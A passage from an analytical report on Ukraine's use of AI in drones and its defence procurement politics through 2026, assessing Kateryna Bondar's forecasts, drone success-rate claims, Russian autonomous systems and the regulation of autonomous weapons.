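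Miroshnychenko gives the example of Ukrspecsystems, a Ukrainian drone maker that announced a plant in Britain with an official delegation present. In August the plant still could not start work because the company lacked permission to transfer its technology. He writes that it is unclear who is responsible for exports and that Western companies are gradually taking Ukraine's place in the market.

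Tax relief has moved faster. Vivdych (2026), in *31 in May, 63 now*, reports that the number of arms makers in a regime that gives them tax breaks and protects their company data doubled between May and October 2026. The new members' average weapons revenue is less than a quarter of the earlier members', so the regime has begun to reach smaller firms.

### The fight over who chooses the weapons

Mykhailo Fedorov, the minister behind the Army of Drones, became defence minister in January 2026 after six years running the digital ministry. He now also controlled the defence ministry's purchasing budget, and he tried to change how the ministry spent it.

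Most purchases are still "by name". The General Staff picks a particular drone from a particular manufacturer, and the ministry's procurement agency signs the contract. Miroshnychenko considers this fast, but open to corruption and bad for competition. Under Fedorov's reform, the military would supply only technical specifications, and the ministry would invite companies to compete. Foreign donors also wanted more transparency, particularly in purchases funded by a European loan. But the specifications came late, and by mid-August the agency had received only a small share of them. The ministry went on buying under the old system, so arms contracts did not stop.

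By then, President Volodymyr Zelensky had removed Fedorov, who left in mid-July after six months as defense minister. Sources cited in *Why Zelensky Removed Fedorov as Ukraine’s Defense Minister* (Osmanqizi, 2026) attribute the removal to his dispute with the commander-in-chief, Oleksandr Syrskyi, over technology, procurement and battlefield priorities. Zelensky acknowledged that the tension between the ministry and the General Staff went beyond the two men, according to *Zelenski postavio šefa ukrajinske obavještajne službe na čelo Ministarstva odbrane* (Federalna, 2026).

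Fedorov believed his procurement reform was a factor, according to China Daily's *Ukraine approves new defense minister* (2026), while Zelensky said Fedorov had been unable to work with Syrskyi. Both explanations could be true, because the reform would have taken the choice of manufacturer away from the General Staff, which gave the two men good reason to clash.

Thousands of people protested in support of Fedorov. Brest (2026) reports in *Zelensky struggles to bridge generational gap in military approach to Russia* that Zelensky then dismissed Syrskyi as well, less than a week after dismissing the minister. Mykhailo Drapatyi is now commander-in-chief.

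Yevhen Khmara became acting defence minister on 16 July, and parliament confirmed him on 19 August with 312 votes. He had commanded the Security Service's Alpha special operations centre since 2023 and had been acting head of the service since January. He therefore knows military technology as a user, unlike Fedorov, who organised and promoted it. Brave1 has survived the change. Khmara himself announced the October competitions to its manufacturers, according to Militarnyi's *Development of Air-to-Air Missiles and Radars* (2026).

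### The missing strategy

Bondar had warned about this kind of conflict, listing competition for resources within the government and poor coordination between defence institutions among the obstacles to military AI. She found no long-term strategy that might have settled such disputes. The Ministry of Defence had published neither an AI strategy nor a formal vision for autonomous systems.

The division of labour between state bodies probably also played a part, besides the causes Bondar names. The ministry that made AI policy did not command the troops or control most purchasing, and the services that used the systems reported to different superiors, so no one below the president could impose a plan on all of them.

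It is less clear how much harm this did. Bondar writes that experimentation with AI after the invasion "emerged organically", without central direction, and she regards the results as a success. A plan written in 2022 might have backed the wrong technology. But computing power, trained specialists and common data standards take years to develop, and a small company with a short contract has little reason to pay for them.

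In August 2026, Miroshnychenko blamed the defence industry's troubles with tenders, contracts and exports on the lack of a state strategy for the industry. He was writing about weapons production in general, so his criticism doesn't show whether the ministry has a plan for AI.

### What became of the advice to Washington?

Bondar makes five recommendations to the US government in her conclusion, but only four in her summary. She wanted the United States to:

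- help Ukraine write a strategy for military AI
- help it build a legal and technical system for sharing battlefield data
- collect feedback on how American drones perform in Ukraine
- include AI, and especially computing equipment, in foreign aid
- train Ukrainian defence entrepreneurs

The summary omits the recommendation about battlefield data, the one Ukraine has since done the most to carry out, through Avengers Labs. But Britain gained access first, so the United States did not get the early advantage Bondar had hoped for.

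Bondar wanted a standard way to report on all the drones that Americans were already sending to Ukraine, including those that start-ups donated through volunteers. Brave1's Test in Ukraine platform partly meets this need. Foreign companies use it to try out their products at the front and get feedback from the soldiers who use them, but it covers only companies that sign up for a trial. Fedorov presented the platform at a conference in Germany, according to UNN's *Opens new opportunities for international defence tech companies in Ukraine*.

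Bondar's proposal for training is hard to assess because she doesn't specify a programme, budget or agency. She is more specific about aid, and names USAID, the American development agency, as the main channel. The Trump administration dismantled USAID in 2025.

European governments have since funded Ukrainian defence technology through joint programmes. In June 2026, Ukraine approved common rules for grants that it funds equally with its partners, and the first programmes have a combined budget of more than €100 million, according to Delo.ua's *Україна запускає Brave International*. It lists Norway, France, Germany, Lithuania and NATO as the partners. The first NATO competition, for defences against drones and other air threats, offers up to €1 million to teams that pair a Ukrainian company with one from a member state, according to InternetUA's *Brave1 та НАТО виділяють до 1 млн євро на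 спільні оборонні розробки* (2026). The winners must test their products through Test in Ukraine.

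## How autonomous were the weapons, and did the forecast hold?

In November 2024, Bondar found that AI was still experimental and nowhere fully autonomous in combat. Most of the brigade commanders and industry representatives she interviewed expected "a transition to semi-autonomous unmanned capabilities in a year or two", after which humans would only have to confirm the strike. That forecast put the transition between November 2025 and November 2026.

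The forecast was about half right. By late 2026, Ukrainian forces had drones that could spot a target before the pilot did, and drones that could finish an attack after losing contact with the pilot. There is much less evidence that pilots in general now do nothing but confirm strikes.

### What AI does on a drone

The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone steers it by radio, and a jammer drowns out the radio link, the satellite navigation signal or both. In the March 2025 CSIS paper, Bondar describes portable Russian jammers that protect valuable equipment within a radius of 200 to 300 metres, and larger ones that cover much wider areas. Ukrainian jammers also disrupt Ukrainian drones. Even without jamming, a hill or a building can block the signal as the drone descends. AI can help with three parts of the flight.

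The first is navigation without GPS. Software compares the camera's view with stored satellite images and terrain data to work out where the drone is. This keeps the drone on its route when GPS is jammed, but the software doesn't choose targets.

Automatic target recognition finds, classifies and tracks objects in a drone's video. According to Bondar, its usual range in combat has grown from 300 metres to about 1 kilometre, and it can reach 2 kilometres in good conditions. The software runs on the drone, so it keeps working when jamming stops people from seeing the video. Fog, darkness, camouflage and inflatable tanks can still fool it. Recognition alone doesn't make a weapon autonomous, because the software may only mark a tank on the screen and leave the decision to the pilot.

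Once the pilot has picked a target, last-mile navigation software keeps it in view and steers the drone into it without further help. If the pilot locks on from outside the jammed area, the drone can complete the attack even if it loses the signal. The software also helps drones hit moving vehicles. Bondar reports radio delays of two to three seconds, in which a truck driving at 60 km/h covers 33 to 50 metres.

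A drone that combined all three functions and did not need a person to approve the target would be an autonomous weapon system. Ukrainian companies sell many of these functions as separate modules, so the step from a piloted drone to an autonomous one can be fairly small.

Human control is also weaker than the phrase "human in the loop" suggests. Bondar writes that operators can override the autonomous functions, but they need a working radio link. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes about 11 seconds to cover the last 300 metres. If jamming has cut the link, the operator can't call off the attack during that time, even if the target turns out to be a civilian or medical vehicle.

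Long-range drones use AI differently. An industry representative told CSIS that some of them navigate by computer vision, which helps them cross a 60-kilometre-wide strip of jammers along the border. The Lyutyi, reportedly responsible for up to 80 percent of successful attacks on Russian oil refineries, flies parts of its route by itself, which partly explains the "important role" that officials had claimed for AI in these strikes. People mainly steer its final approach, whereas an FPV drone with last-mile navigation flies that stage by itself after a person has steered it towards the target.

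### Do AI drones hit four times as often?

In the best-known figures from the March 2025 paper, Bondar writes that autonomous navigation raises the strike success rate from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and that a mission may need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. She summarises this as making strikes "three to four times more likely to succeed".

"Three to four times" fits only the bottom of the range implied by these percentages. Going from 20 to 70 percent is a 3.5-fold increase, but going from 10 to 80 percent is an eightfold one.

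The number of drones used provides another check. If each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success, the average number of drones needed for one hit is 1 divided by the success rate.

| Type of mission | Success rate | Average drones per hit |
|---|---|---|
| Most small FPV missions, according to front-line operators | 10–15% | 6.7–10 |
| Bondar's main "before" figure | 10–20% | 5–10 |
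| Highly skilled pilots | 30–50% | 2–3.3 |
| With autonomous navigation | 70–80% | 1.25–1.4 |

Eight or nine drones per target implies a success rate of 11 to 12.5 percent, which matches what the operators reported. Reducing that to 1.25 to 1.4 drones would raise the success rate roughly 6 to 7 times. Highly skilled pilots start from a higher rate, so their improvement is only 1.4 to 2.7 times. Kirichenko (2025), writing for the US Army War College, uses this higher starting rate and reports a rise from 30–50 percent to around 80 percent. The software probably helps beginners most, which fits Bondar's finding that soldiers can learn to use the autonomous functions in less than a day.

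Real attempts are not independent, and some targets are much harder to hit than others. Suppose each drone has a 25 percent chance of hitting an exposed target and a 5 percent chance of hitting one protected by jammers, and half of all targets are of each kind. Exposed targets then need 4 drones on average and protected ones need 20, so the overall average is 12 drones per hit. Calculating from the average success rate of 15 percent would give only 6.7. If AI helps most against jammers, it could save more drones than the average success rates imply.

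It's harder to know whether the success rates are right in the first place. Bondar relies on the fact that several interviewees from different military organisations and companies agreed on them. Some of them sell the technology, and they may all have been repeating a number already going around. GZERO Media's undated *Ukraine deploys AI-powered drones against Russia* gives 80 percent only as the hit rate that new drones could achieve "if successful".

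The "70 to 80 percent" figure also depends on which flights people count. If it covers only drones that got close enough to lock on, it leaves out those that crashed or lost their signal on the way. Pilots may also use the better drones on large vehicles in clear weather. A hit does not always destroy the target, either. Bondar writes that the software gets the drone to within a "reasonable radius", so it may hit a tank without hitting a weak spot.

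A proper test would randomly assign missions to similar drones with or without the software, using the same pilots and the same kinds of target. The testers would define success in advance, count every launch and have someone outside the company check the video. Delta's records of verified hits could help, but calculating a success rate also requires records of the misses.

The army can still decide whether to buy the software without knowing the exact figure. The Fourth Law, a Ukrainian company, makes a last-mile module that costs around $50 to $100. Adding a $100 module to a $400 drone raises its price by a quarter, so the module pays for itself if the success rate also rises by at least a quarter. The smallest gain in the table, from 50 to 70 percent, is a rise of two-fifths.

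### One drone in 200

In 2024, Ukrainian forces began buying 10,000 drones with AI-enhanced autonomy. Ukraine built about 2 million drones that year, so the order equaled 0.5 percent of production. If all 10,000 were FPV drones that hit their targets 75 percent of the time, and the rest of that year's 1.5 million FPV drones hit 15 percent of the time, the AI drones would account for only about 3 percent of the hits.

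This order isn't a full count of the AI drones in use, because manufacturers can add AI modules to ordinary drones. The Fourth Law told CSIS that dozens of manufacturers were already using its module. Foreign companies had also delivered reconnaissance drones with onboard AI, including about 1,000 from the American company Skydio and more than 500 from Quantum Systems, which is based partly in Germany. Still, the numbers support Bondar's 2024 judgment that AI was a small and experimental part of the war.

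Bondar's 2024 report praised Ukraine's progress with drone swarms, in which drones share information and adjust their actions together instead of each having its own pilot. Four months later, she wrote that Ukraine had conducted only small experiments and had yet to field a true swarm.

### Did semi-autonomous drones arrive on time?

Whether the forecast held depends on what "semi-autonomous" means, and Bondar uses the word in two ways. In the forecast, the machine does everything except confirm the strike. In March 2025, she called an FPV drone with the VGI-9 targeting system "semiautonomous", although its pilot flies it to the area, searches for the target and locks on. By this looser definition, the forecast had come true within four months.

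The stricter definition requires software that both finds and chases targets. In March 2025, The Fourth Law had a five-stage plan for full autonomy, and only the first stage, last-mile guidance, was in mass production. The second was a drone that drops a bomb by itself and then returns control to the pilot, and the third was automatic targeting. Both were still in testing. The last two stages were navigation without GPS and automatic take-off and landing.

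Ukraine said that the drones that hit Russian aircraft in June 2025 used AI to find and strike their targets when they lost their signal, according to a Business Insider article excerpted in the Institute for the Study of War's *Ukraine says the drones that hit Russian aircraft used AI*. This takes more autonomy than following a target that a pilot has already locked onto. But people had chosen the air bases, and a large aircraft at an air base is easier to identify than a truck on a road. The institute found that neither side was yet using AI drones at scale.

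Evidence from 2026 points to wider use. In January, Newser's *Ukraine's AI-Driven Drones* (2026), summarising a New York Times investigation, described drones on both sides that could increasingly fly, hunt and strike with little human control. Some completed the last seconds of an attack by themselves. In June, AsiaOne's *Ukraine's defence AI chief predicts 'new paradigm' of warfare* (2026) reported that AI was already flying drones at targets for Ukraine.

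The clearest description of something like the forecast is in Радіо Свобода's *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»* ("Found it, hit it. Now without an operator", 2026), a report on how Ukrainian forces use AI. One person quoted in it says the software can detect a target from a kilometre away when the pilot can't see it, and mark it with a square. Hitting targets without an operator, as the title describes, would go beyond the forecast if it were ordinary practice, but one enthusiastic user's account can't show how common such drones are.

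Sceptics think the progress is less impressive than it sounds. The Kyiv Independent compares last-mile targeting to the focus tracking that ordinary cameras have had for years, and notes that a pilot still has to select the target. It credits The Fourth Law mainly with making the tracking more reliable. But the company's founder, Yaroslav Azhnyuk, told WhoWhatWhy that it was already testing drones that take off, identify targets and pursue them autonomously. He hopes full autonomy will multiply the strength of Ukraine's FPV forces "by a factor of 100".

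Azhnyuk has a product to sell, and his hundredfold gain can't come from accuracy alone, because a drone that already hits 70 percent of the time can improve by less than half. The rest would have to come from one person controlling many drones, which requires software that people can trust without watching every flight. Both undated articles are consistent with last-mile guidance being in regular use while full autonomy is still being tested.

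President Volodymyr Zelensky's warning to the United Nations in September 2026 also suggests that the transition was incomplete. He said there was a real possibility that AI, not just humans, would begin making battlefield decisions as early as the following year, according to Developpez.com's *Volodymyr Zelensky a déclaré à l'ONU que la guerre en Ukraine*. He was arguing for slowing this process and ending the war first, so he had a reason to make the danger sound close. But his warning implies that he thought people were still making the decisions two months before the forecast period ended.

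РБК-Україна's *Рік до війни без людей?* (2026), an October article on experts' responses, likewise treats a radical change as possibly months away. The official interviewed in June expected the larger change to come over several years, as separate AI systems join into networks that speed up decisions across the battlefield. On that view, a network that can direct the searches of thousands of drones matters more than a drone that picks its own target.

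The commanders and manufacturers were therefore roughly right about what the technology could do by late 2026, but too optimistic if they meant that most units would be using it. They also expected a person to approve every strike, but Russian forces may already have carried out some strikes without that approval.

### Did Russia get there first?

Bondar published two reports on Russian military AI in 2026. The April report, on drones, describes a coordinated system that connects state policy, civilian technology and lessons from combat. Russia takes existing AI tools, tries them in battle and expands the use of those that work. The other report, CSIS's *How Russia Is Reshaping Command and Control for AI-Enabled Warfare*, describes a similar change in military software. Russia no longer gives priority to building one comprehensive automated command system, and is adding, step by step, software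 that troops need. Ukraine had made much the same change when it dropped Dzvin for Delta.

Bondar claims that Russia has "likely" fielded a fully autonomous unmanned system in combat. She discusses this in the CSIS podcast *Unpacking Russian Military AI with Kateryna Bondar*, whose published summary doesn't identify the system. If she is right, her 2024 finding that no such system was in use on the battlefield no longer holds, although it may have been correct at the time.

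Other evidence suggests that Russia has put AI in its strike drones. Bondar writes in *Inside Russia's plan to build autonomous drone swarms* that Ukrainian military sources reported AI in Shahed-136 attack drones in December 2024. Frontliner's *How Russia's approach to using AI in the war against Ukraine* also describes partial integration of AI into drones that attack Ukrainian cities. Neither article establishes that the drones are fully autonomous, since a Shahed could use AI to navigate to a power station that a Russian officer chose the day before.

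It is also hard to tell from wreckage whether a drone chose its own target. A powerful onboard computer shows that the drone could have run recognition software, but not that the software chose the target. The absence of a radio link would be stronger evidence, because nobody could then have approved a target the drone found in flight. Investigators would still need to rule out a target programmed before launch, so it is sensible to call such a conclusion "likely".

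Bondar had earlier told Nover that Ukraine was still ahead of Russia in software. Both claims could be true, because an army can field a fully autonomous weapon first either by having better technology or by being willing to accept more mistakes.

### Who decides what a machine may attack?

Ukraine has placed few formal limits on such weapons. The Ministry of Digital Transformation said in a white paper that it would not regulate military AI. Bondar told GZERO Media that the paper has no legal force and that Ukraine "won't stop anyone from developing autonomous weapons". Ukrainian law didn't define an autonomous weapon when she examined it in 2025, so it would also be hard to say which products a ban covered.

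In the 2024 report, Bondar names only one AI-related regulatory initiative involving the Ministry of Defence, the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of AI and Autonomy. The United States launched this legally non-binding declaration in 2023 to encourage countries to agree on how to develop and use military AI responsibly. The Unmanned Systems Forces were also testing a doctrine for using unmanned systems, with instructions for every level from squad to battalion. The doctrine could standardise tactics, but Bondar describes no rule in it about when a machine may select a target.

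Ukraine also says it wants to comply with international law. No treaty specifically covers autonomous weapons, but the ordinary laws of war apply to every weapon, so Bondar's joke in the GZERO interview that the relevant laws "don't exist" is too sweeping. Soldiers must distinguish civilians from combatants and must not attack people who are surrendering, whatever software they use.

The argument for leaving developers alone is that Ukraine is fighting a larger enemy and cannot risk delay. Skydio's X2 drone shows the danger of requirements that are slow to change. The company designed it around American military requirements from the early 2010s, when jamming was a minor concern, and it performed badly in Ukraine in 2022. Skydio's staff made more than 30 visits over the next two years while developing a better drone. Those were purchasing requirements, not AI rules, but a law that fixed technical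 standards in advance could go out of date in the same way. Autonomy could also keep soldiers away from the front, which the Ukrainian military regards as its central goal.

One objection to autonomous weapons is that they may attack the wrong people. ZIR System, a Ukrainian company, makes software that recognises civilian cars and minivans as well as infantry, tanks and artillery. There is a military reason to recognise civilian vehicles, because soldiers travel in them, but a minivan's shape doesn't show whether soldiers or a family are inside. Recognising a person as infantry also doesn't establish whether that person is wounded or trying to surrender.

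Friendly troops are at risk too. In 2024, the deputy commander-in-chief listed "friend or foe" identification among the technologies the army needed. Both armies use Soviet-designed vehicles, and a model that detects tanks very well may still be unable to tell whose they are. Bondar told GZERO that, for this reason, keeping a human in the loop is "more like a safety measure" than a purely ethical choice.

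Accountability becomes harder to preserve as people make fewer of the decisions. Investigators can at least ask a pilot who picked a target what he or she saw, but if software picked it, the responsibility could fall on the commander who sent the drone, the official who approved it or the company that trained the model. Bondar warns that the people using these models often can't explain the models' decisions. A commander's habit of requiring confirmation helps, but the next commander can drop it, and pressure to do so will grow if Russia stops waiting for human approval.

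Ukraine could regulate the riskiest uses without slowing down everything else. It could require a person to approve attacks on people and vehicles, while allowing navigation software and automated defence against drones. Navigation software doesn't choose people to kill, and a drone that attacks other drones is much less likely to hit a civilian than one hunting vehicles on a road. The company The Fourth Law plans to automate this kind of defence. The rule would still have to cover what happens when the radio link fails.

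Zelensky has instead sought international limits. In September 2025, according to KSL's *Zelenskyy tells UN*, he called at the United Nations for global rules on AI in weapons. That was a year before he asked countries to slow down. Seeking global rules conflicts with his government's permissive policy less than it seems to, because a Ukrainian law would restrain only Ukraine. UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* still treats how to balance survival, autonomy and ethics as an open question.
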